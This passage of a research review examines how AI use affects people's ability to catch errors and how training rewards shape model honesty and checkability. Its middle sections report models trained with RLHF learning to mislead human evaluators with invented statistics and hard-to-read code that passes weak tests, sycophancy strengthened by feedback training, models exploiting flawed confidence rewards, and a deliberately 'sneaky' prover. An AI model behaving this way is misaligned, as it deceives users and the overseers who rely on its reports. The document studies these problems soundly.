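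Researchers can measure this kind of loss by having one group use a model repeatedly while a comparison group does the same tasks without it, and giving both groups an unaided test before and after. The model's effect is the first group's change minus the second group's. Suppose people who use a model go from catching 60% of planted errors to catching 55%. If the comparison group improves from 60% to 70% through practice, using the model reduced the catch rate by 15 percentage points relative to working without it. If the comparison group also falls from 60% to 55%, perhaps because the second test was harder, using the model had no effect.

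### Four weeks with a fact-checking chatbot

Rani, Danry and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab studied repeated use over four weeks (*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, 2025). Of 105 recruits, 67 passed the attention checks and completed all three sessions, which were two weeks apart. In each session, they judged whether four news headlines, each shown with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot, which searched the web and argued for the right answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged four new items without the chatbot.

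After talking to the chatbot, people were 21.3 percentage points more accurate on the items they had discussed. But on new items, they were 15.3 points less accurate in week 4 than in the first session, or about 0.6 fewer correct items per person. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a decline from before the study started, but people took both tests right after using the chatbot.

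The test at the start of each session is a better measure of lasting loss, because people took it two weeks after their last conversation. Accuracy on that test fell by 6.8 points between the first session and week 4, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7. Rani and colleagues think people partly recovered between sessions, and that short-term dependence or tiredness explains some of the larger fall. By a rough calculation, though, the difference between the two falls could be due to chance.

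Nearly all of the larger fall came from fake items, where accuracy dropped by about 13 points every two weeks. Accuracy on real items barely changed. If people had only become more trusting, they should have got more real items right, so they seem to have become worse at telling real from fake.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the chatbot caused the decline. People may have put in less effort as the sessions became familiar, or the later items may have been harder. The results show that three sessions of very effective help produced no measurable improvement in people's own judgement. They are less informative about catching a chatbot's mistakes, because the researchers had already removed the six items that it classified wrongly.

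About a quarter of participants (18 of 67) began sceptical of the chatbot but came to feel it was teaching them to spot fakes. The 15.3-point fall is an average for the whole sample, so it doesn't show that these 18 got worse. The groupings are also loosely defined, since the researchers quote the same remarks from one participant to illustrate both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

The team's earlier study, *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (2025), found that unassisted accuracy neither rose nor fell after a single session. Its 80 participants were about 60% accurate at first, 90% accurate with the chatbot, and 60% accurate again on new items without it.

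Using a model could make people worse at catching errors for at least three reasons. The café owner may forget how to read a notice because she no longer practices. She may still know how, but overestimate the model or her own understanding. Or she may know that models make mistakes but have developed a habit of not checking. Telling people that a test contains errors and paying them to find the errors should overcome much of that habit, but it wouldn't restore a lost skill.

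### Lost practice

The clearest evidence on practice comes from people learning something new. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. In two pilot studies, 25–35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers checked screen recordings in the main experiment.

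Anthropic, which develops Claude and employs Tamkin, reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test the skill most relevant to catching a model's mistakes in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and fixed them themselves, which probably taught them how to debug. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

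This experiment measured how much skill people failed to gain in one session. It did not test whether repeated use weakens skills they already have. People also took the quiz right after the session, so the gap might shrink or grow with time.

A larger experiment found much less harm. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) had 704 UK adults practise arithmetic with fractions, then take a test without AI. People with an ordinary AI assistant scored 77% during practice and 62% on the test, while those who practised without one scored 68% and 65%. The 3-point gap on the test could easily be due to chance. The assistant gave only guidance unless people asked for the answer. They asked on just 18% of the problems, so most people still got plenty of practice.

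People may ask AI for answers more often outside experiments than in them. FutureEd describes data from the maths platform ALEKS, where high-school students spent 31% less time on word problems by late 2025 than before ChatGPT's launch, and college students spent 27% less. Time spent on graphing problems, which are harder to give to a chatbot, stayed about the same. The researchers think some students were spending only seconds on word problems because AI was answering them.

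How much people do themselves may matter more than how often they ask for help. In Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, 124 people solved logic puzzles in three phases. Nobody had AI help in the first and last phases, but in the second, some could trade points for a correct hint. Those who spent more of their time working alone before asking for a hint improved more, and the number of hints made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for this. All three groups improved. The group that could get hints for few points improved least, but the evidence that it improved less than the group without hints was weak.

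### Misplaced confidence

Someone who has lost a skill, or never learned it, may not notice while the model keeps the results good. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the scores of people who used hints overstated how well they would do afterwards. An employer who judged them by their assisted work would overestimate what they could do without help, and so might the people themselves.

In a study led by Aalto University in Finland, Fernandes and colleagues measured how well people judge the work they do with AI help. They gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once per problem. Participants got 13.0 right on average but thought they had got 16.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, and an earlier sample of 3,543 people without AI had averaged 9.5.

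Participants also thought ChatGPT alone would have got 17.7 right, about four too many. They overrated ChatGPT by about as much as they overrated their own assisted scores, so they may have been confident mainly because they trusted ChatGPT. Working through the problems didn't make them more cautious, since before starting they had expected to get 16.0 right.

People who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their scores less accurately. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people who reported knowing more about AI were better at rejecting wrong answers. Knowing how models work may help people recognize bad answers but not estimate how many they have missed.

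Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that a second study with 452 people replicated the findings, and that most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per problem. Both studies measured how people judged their scores, not how their skill changed, so neither shows that using ChatGPT made people worse at logic. But someone who thinks she got 16 or 17 answers right when she got 13 has less reason to look for mistakes or to practise.

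### A habit of not checking

Experienced doctors are a useful test of the third cause because they are unlikely to forget a well-practised skill quickly. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such a system. Zhou reviews the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025).

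The 19 doctors, who had 28 years' experience on average, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and 22.4% of 648 patients after it. They may have become used to waiting for the AI to mark adenomas, since they probably hadn't forgotten in a few months what one looks like. Zhou mentions another study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on.

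However, the patients differed between the two periods. More of the later patients were men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so this difference should have raised the detection rate. Other differences could have lowered it, and the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking. Advanced adenomas matter most, and the number found per patient hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill after using AI, and notes that seasonal changes could also explain the drop in the detection rate.

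A newer trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
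| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed reliably between the first period and the last. The results make a lasting fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period. The trial also had no comparison group, so the experience doctors gained over the years could have hidden some loss.

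Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they were tested, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone, which would fit a habit better than a lost skill. Even so, people who use chatbots every day may never stop for long enough to recover.

The conversations in the MIT study show little sign of such a habit. Over the four weeks, the share of people's messages that agreed with the chatbot rose from 20.9% to 28.5%, but the share that questioned it also rose, from 12.8% to 15.6%. Agreeing more often was reasonable because the chatbot was usually right.

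### Getting help without losing the skill

Not everyone in Shen and Tamkin's experiment learned less with AI. The researchers watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the participants who had AI by how they used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
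| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write all the code | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check their code | 4 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged 69% on the quiz, about the same as programmers without AI, while the other 12 averaged 33%. The groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better learners. Still, the people who left debugging to the AI scored lowest and took the longest, at 31 minutes.

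Experiments that vary the kind of help give stronger evidence. Maier and colleagues report that Bastani and colleagues also tested a second version of the chatbot, with safeguards to make it act more like a tutor, and that this version prevented the drop in exam performance. However, other research suggests that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners, and people may get the answer from another chatbot.

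Maier and colleagues therefore left the answers available, but after each practice problem they told some people how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. People who got this feedback asked for the answer on 13% of problems, compared with 18% for those who didn't, and scored 67% on the unaided test, compared with 62%. Two further groups earned more points for doing more of the work themselves, and feedback had a similar effect on their scores (64% with feedback and 58% without). The points had no clear benefit. Overall, the feedback brought people back to about the level of those who had practised without AI. A model could do something similar for the café owner by mentioning, after her third notice, that it had found every deadline for her.

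In the MIT study, people whose chatbot asked more guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fake items on their own afterwards, though slightly worse during the conversation. Danry, one of the researchers, told MIT News that "it's very much a trade-off between speed and effort". The evidence for this pattern is weak, because the researchers compared many kinds of chatbot behaviour with several measures of accuracy, and a few such links would appear by chance.

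AI can also help people while they are learning a skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports on six doctors. Those who had trained with AI detection later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. With so few doctors, the difference may reflect who they were or who taught them.

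### Teaching people where a model fails

Instead of practising every task herself, a user could learn which tasks a model is bad at. Cabrera and colleagues' participants caught more errors after such lessons. But when Mozannar and colleagues (2023) taught people about the weaknesses of a language model, GPT-3.5, the lessons didn't make them more accurate at answering multiple-choice questions with the model's help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*.

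An area of weakness is worth teaching if it accounts for many of the model's errors and the model fails often enough there. Stringham and colleagues measure the first with coverage, the share of all the model's errors that fall in the area, and the second with the error ratio, the number of wrong answers in the area divided by the number of right ones. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 tax questions wrong. If 12 of the 100 questions are about deadlines and the model gets 6 of those wrong, deadlines have a coverage of 6/20, or 30%, and an error ratio of 6/6, or 1.

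The researchers looked for areas with an error ratio of at least 0.5, or at least one wrong answer for every two right ones. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 had five such areas, which contained 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which contained 11.2%. Someone who checked only for that weakness would miss nearly 89% of GPT-4o's errors. As models improve, their remaining errors may be harder to sum up in a short lesson, and users need a new lesson for each new model.

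Finding the weaknesses automatically is also difficult. Stringham and colleagues scored how well descriptions matched known weaknesses, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The method from the 2023 study averaged no more than 3.25 for any model, and descriptions that score 3 often leave out something important. Giving GPT-4o the wrong answers and asking what they had in common usually worked better, with averages of up to 4.5.

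The 2023 study may also have used the wrong measure, since accuracy won't improve if people doubt the model but don't know the right answer themselves. Stringham and colleagues instead asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, before and after a lesson on its strengths and weaknesses. Eighteen became better at anticipating its failures. But the participants, who were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, saw the same questions both times, and there was no comparison group.

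The lesson also made people worse at anticipating the model's failures in some subjects. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. They seem to have applied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses to questions those descriptions didn't fit. If the café owner learns that a model confuses deadlines but is good at explaining tax rules, she may check every date and stop checking whether it has applied the right rule.

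## Which training rewards hide mistakes, and which teach a model to state its doubt?

Lessons about a model's weak spots go out of date with each new model. A developer could instead train the model to state its doubt where it is likely to be wrong. Whether this works depends on the reward, the score that training pushes the model to raise. If a confident guess scores higher on average than "I'm not sure", training will produce confident guesses.

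### Being right and looking right

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually works like this:

1. A model that already writes fluently produces several outputs for each of many requests.
2. People rate the outputs, or pick the better of two.
3. The developer trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict those ratings.
4. The first model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

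*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three scores that an output could get: one for correctness, which is what the developer wants; the rating of a person with limited time; and the reward model's prediction of that rating. Training uses only the prediction, so it can reward mistakes that raters miss.

Suppose raters approve 95% of right answers, 40% of clumsily argued wrong answers and 70% of well-argued wrong ones. A model that is right half the time and argues clumsily when it is wrong gets approval for 67.5% of its answers. If it learns to argue well for its wrong answers, approval rises to 82.5%, although it is still right only half the time. To get the same increase through accuracy alone, it would have to be right about 77% of the time. Training will tend to favor whichever change is easier, and when the model has no way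 to find the right answer, only better arguments can raise its score.

### An experiment on misleading answers

Wen and colleagues used two tasks to test whether RLHF has this effect. In the first, a small Llama 2 model answered a two-option question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, a small DeepSeek model wrote a program to solve a problem. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and a general one trained on users' preferences between chatbots. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

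The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge outputs from before and after the training. Readers had three minutes and could consult the passage, while programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | Mistaken judgements, before → after |
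|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models barely became more accurate, but people approved their outputs more often. The miss rate, or the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, rose by 24.1 points on reading questions with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on programs. Wen and colleagues, who call this the false-positive rate, calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise.

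If accuracy stayed the same, the figures imply that nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong outputs, so people had become worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, not just more generous. Laziness doesn't explain the change, because readers used the full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code.

The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

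### Problems with the experiment

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll planned to build on this work but found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). In the reading task, the code cut each story off after a few hundred words during training. The researchers asked GPT-4o to compare the shortened stories with the originals, and it judged that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the story.

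The model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognize it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. One would expect this if the reward depended only on the model's argument and not on the letter it chose.

They then fixed the training for the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model give its argument before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at chance, about 50%. (A training curve in their appendix runs from 36% to 70%.) When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story explains most of the improvement.

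Chandna and colleagues also report that reward hacking, which they define as the reward rising while accuracy falls, disappeared even with the shortened stories. The original result may therefore have depended partly on the older model or the order of argument and answer. But this definition of reward hacking leaves out a model whose accuracy stays flat while its arguments become more persuasive, which is close to what Wen and colleagues reported.

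The programming task had similar but milder problems. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that training or the training with the task-specific reward model, which produced the 24.1-point rise. The original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, because human raters can't check everything either. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentioned these limits and presented its setup as standard practice.

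Nobody repeated the human study with the repaired model, so its remaining errors might still have become more convincing, but the harm would probably be smaller. Even if people accepted 70% of its wrong answers, as they did after the original training, they would accept about 20 wrong answers in every 100 answers overall, compared with 35 for the original model.

The human results are still useful evidence, because the people judging the reading answers had the passages and were misled anyway. Wen and colleagues showed that a model can learn to mislead people when it can't find the truth and its reward doesn't depend on the truth. That could happen whenever raters assess work that is too long or difficult for them to check. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the model and raters have the information they need, and the 24-point figure is not an estimate for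 commercial chatbots. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on feedback from their own users.

### Raters mark down doubt and reward agreement

Raters may also prefer some answers for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Relying on the Unreliable* examined training data for a public reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.5% of those they preferred. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.9% against 2.7%. Raters therefore seem to have disliked doubt more than they liked emphasis. The differences are small, and raters may have rejected some of the hedged answers because they were less useful.

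The reward model penalized hedging. The researchers gave it questions about capital cities, paired with only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's", so accuracy could not affect the scores. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. A model trained on these scores would learn to state its guesses plainly, which can mislead users, because most of them take a plain statement as a sign of confidence. The GPT-3 and Llama 2 models in the study hedged more than they emphasized before RLHF and did the reverse afterwards.

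*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found a similar bias when the confidence was a number. When two copies of an answer differed only in the confidence score attached, reward models consistently rated the copy with the higher confidence score above the other, including when people had originally rejected the answer.

Agreeing with the user can also earn a model a higher rating. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis by Sharma and colleagues in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier work in which some kinds of sycophancy became stronger after RLHF. If the café owner mentions in her question that she thinks she has 60 days, a rater who doesn't know the rule may well prefer the reply that confirms it. Training on many such ratings would make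 a model more likely to agree with users when they are wrong.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers don't need raters when a computer can check the answer, as it often can in mathematics. The usual reward is then 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The model can't raise this score by arguing persuasively, though it can still get the reward through a lucky guess.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare grading a model only on correct answers to an exam with no penalty for wrong ones. "I don't know" always scores 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, so a model can't raise its score by admitting doubt, however unsure it is. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

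Kalai and colleagues trace factual errors, such as wrong birthdays, to the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Nothing else about a person helps predict their birthday, so the model has to memorize it. They argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model will probably get at least a fifth of them wrong. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know" to those questions instead. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can decline to answer.

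Tests discourage models from stating doubt. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting doubt. Suppose two models know the same things, but one abstains on the 30 questions out of 100 that it is least sure about, while the other guesses and gets 6 of them right. Under this grading, the model that guesses scores 6 percentage points higher.

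| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score if wrong answers cost nothing | Score if wrong answers cost 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains when unsure | 65 | 5 | 30 | 65 | 50 |
| Always guesses | 71 | 29 | 0 | 71 | −16 |

The model that guesses scores higher on the usual measure, although it makes nearly six times as many mistakes. A developer who wants to top the rankings has a reason to train a model to guess.

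### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold, t, and telling the model what it is. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is positive only when p is greater than t, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above the threshold. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives 2 for this example, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers, so it should abstain. One that is 90% sure can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

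The right threshold depends on the stakes. If a wrong deadline would harm the café owner nine times as much as a right one would help her, the threshold should be 0.9. For a pub quiz, it could be 0. In theory, stating the threshold in the question lets the same model serve both purposes.

An early attempt to train a model this way, called Explicit Risk Thresholding, failed. The model made about as many errors whatever threshold it was given. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced this to how the training algorithm compares several answers to the same question. It subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half of the answers are right and half are wrong. At a threshold of t = 0.5, their rewards are 1 and −1. At t = 0.9, they are 1 and −9. After the division, both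 pairs become 1 and −1, so the model never learns that mistakes are penalized more at the higher threshold.

He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the rewards at high thresholds as training went on, so that a few huge penalties would not make it unstable. As they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions that a small Qwen model declined to answer rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of 90%. When it had to answer everything, it did about as well as a model trained with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards (46.6% against 47.1%, averaged over eight benchmarks).

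The shortfall varied widely between tests. On school mathematics, the model met every threshold tested. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of obscure facts, it knew only about 5% of the answers and hadn't learned to recognize that it didn't know the rest. When it chose to answer, its accuracy was 38 points below the threshold on average.

### Rewarding honest percentages

A model can also give its best answer and a percentage chance that it is correct, so users can decide how much confidence they need before relying on it. To train this, a developer needs what statisticians call a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best average score for stating the true probability.

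The best-known proper rule is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Suppose a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. If it claims 95%, its average cost is

0.6 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.95)² = 0.3625.

If a model has a 60% chance of being right and claims 60%, its average penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. In general, when the true chance is p and the claim is q, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The claim affects only the second term, which is zero only when q equals p.

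Squaring the gap matters. The next table shows what happens if the developer uses the plain gap instead.

| Claimed confidence (true chance 60%) | Average squared gap | Average plain gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 95% | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With the plain gap, the model does best by claiming to be certain, so a rule that looks reasonable would train it to exaggerate.

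A model could still get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add 1 point for a right answer and subtract the Brier score. If the model honestly reports its probability p of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model gains nothing by deliberately giving a worse one.

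The logarithmic score, another common proper rule, doesn't work here because it punishes mistakes much more heavily. With a 60% chance of being right and the same 1-point bonus, an honest answer earns −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with almost no confidence earns about 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that models learn to exploit rewards like this on some questions in ordinary datasets.

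Tan and colleagues also show that Damani and colleagues' reward is closely related to the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose. Suppose a model claiming 60% confidence enters every quiz with a threshold t below 0.6 and abstains from the rest. If each quiz is weighted by 2(1 − t), the model's rewards add up to 0.84 when it is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, exactly what Damani and colleagues' formula would give it. Stating a percentage therefore works like deciding when to answer for all users at once.

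### Does training on these rewards work?

Damani and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) later repeated the method on other models, using mathematics problems. In the table, lower ECE (calibration error) and higher AUC (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones) are better.

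| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUC | ECE on new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B: right or wrong only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same model with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B: right or wrong only | 59.5% | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| The same model with the Brier term | 52.1% | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| The same model with Lee and Lee's reward | 56.7% | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

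When models were rewarded only for correctness, their stated confidence was useless for finding errors. Adding the Brier term to the reward made it informative. Damani and colleagues also asked the model trained without the Brier term to reason about its uncertainty before giving a percentage. Its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the Brier-trained model's improvement came from the reward.

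Damani and colleagues' model lost about 1 point of accuracy, a small loss in exchange for knowing which answers to check. Lee and Lee's Llama model lost more than 7 points, though their two Qwen models lost 2 points or less. In theory, the Brier term shouldn't reduce accuracy, but the proof assumes that training finds the best possible model, and a small model may not learn to answer correctly and to state its doubt equally well.

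Under Lee and Lee's own reward, the model also states how confident it is in its reasoning. The reward penalizes a gap between that confidence and the model's confidence in its answer when the answer is right, and penalizes confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. Training with this reward recovered more than half of the accuracy that the Llama model had lost and improved its calibration.

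### Questions unlike the training data

Calibration was much worse on new subjects. The confidence of Damani and colleagues' model was off by an average of 3 points on the kind of question it had trained on, but by 21 points on other questions. That is still better than the conventionally trained model, which was off by 46 points.

Better calibration also did not always make errors easier to find. On new subjects, Lee and Lee's Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.50 with right-or-wrong rewards and 0.20 with the Brier term. But its AUC rose only from 0.50 to 0.54, so its percentages still barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The model had mainly learned to state lower confidence overall. The café owner's deadline would be a new subject for a model trained on mathematics.

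These experiments used models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, probably far smaller than leading commercial models. Larger models may be better at applying the skill to new subjects, but these results can't show whether they are.

### Doubt in longer answers

A single percentage is also a poor guide to a long answer. Suppose a model drafts the café owner's objection and makes ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. A model that reported 60% for the whole letter would be perfectly calibrated, but she wouldn't know which claim to check. Kalai and colleagues count a response as wrong if it contains even one false statement, though they acknowledge that counting the false statements would be natural.

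Tan and colleagues mention a method that attaches a confidence score to each sentence and rewards the score according to whether the sentence is factually correct. The café owner could use these scores. But someone or something has to judge every sentence during training, and if the judge misses a mistake, the model will learn to be confident about it, which is the same problem developers face with human raters.

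Most users also never ask for a percentage. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how often models hedge without being asked. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so hedging separated wrong answers from right ones barely better than chance (AUC 0.56). When models tried to answer questions that left out information they needed, they neither pointed out the gap nor stated their assumptions in 94% of attempts. The café owner's question has the same gap if she doesn't say which tax or country she means. None of the rewards above directly trains a model to mention such a gap in an ordinary reply.

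### Will readers act on the doubt?

Readers can learn which answers to trust when a model expresses doubt in the right places. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, 25 people answered 50 trivia questions with a model that hedged only when it was wrong, and they found out after each question whether they had been right to rely on it. After about 20 questions, they relied on 99% of its confident answers and about 1% of its hedged ones.

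This worked less well for another group, who saw five confident mistakes among the first 20 questions. On questions where the wording matched accuracy, they made the right choice 86% of the time, compared with 98% for a group that had seen five needless hedges instead. Early overconfidence may therefore make later, better-placed hedges less useful. Without feedback after each answer, ordinary users would also learn more slowly.

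*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared ideal hedges, placed on every wrong message and no correct ones, with hedges based on an AI system's own uncertainty. The ideal hedges reduced people's acceptance of wrong messages from 59% to 34% and hardly changed their acceptance of correct ones. The system's own hedges fell on 29 wrong messages and 13 correct ones. Acceptance of the flagged errors fell from 57% to 41%, but acceptance of correct messages also fell, by 18 points. Neither change was statistically reliable, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that the system's own hedges helped people tell wrong messages from correct ones.

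## Can models be trained to make their work checkable and to accept correction?

Even when a model says "I'm not sure" in the right place, the café owner still has to find the mistake herself. Developers have tried to make that easier by training models to write solutions that are simpler to check, to criticize other models' work and to report their own faults. A developer could also train a model to change its answer only when a user brings good evidence. In most of this work, automated judges provide the training rewards, so a method can succeed in training without helping anyone like her.

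### Solutions that a weaker model can follow

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the prover, to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. They aimed for two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even one written to fool it.

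The training repeats three steps:

1. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones. The researchers know the right answers, so they can mark every solution.
2. The prover writes new solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it should be right and convincing, and in the sneaky role it should be wrong and convincing.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training material, so a trick that worked in one round is likely to fail in the next.

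The prover's reward depends on how the verifier's score for a solution compares with the average for its other attempts at the same problem.

| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Right, score above average | Gains the difference | Loses the difference |
| Wrong, score above average | Loses the difference | Gains the difference |
| Score below average | −1 | −1 |

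A helpful prover therefore loses points for making a wrong answer convincing, whereas in RLHF it would gain them whenever raters missed the mistake.

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues tested the effect on people by giving contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. They started with a model trained only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unreadable, and people made nearly twice as many errors in judging them. Over successive rounds of training with the verifier, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end they did about as well as they had with the original model, which wrote clearly but was wrong more often.

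The method therefore kept training from making solutions harder to check, but it didn't make them easier to check than they were at the start. Kirchner and colleagues also report only how many judgements were correct, which doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms. Keeping solutions clear also limited the prover's accuracy, which rose only half as much as that of the model trained for right answers alone.

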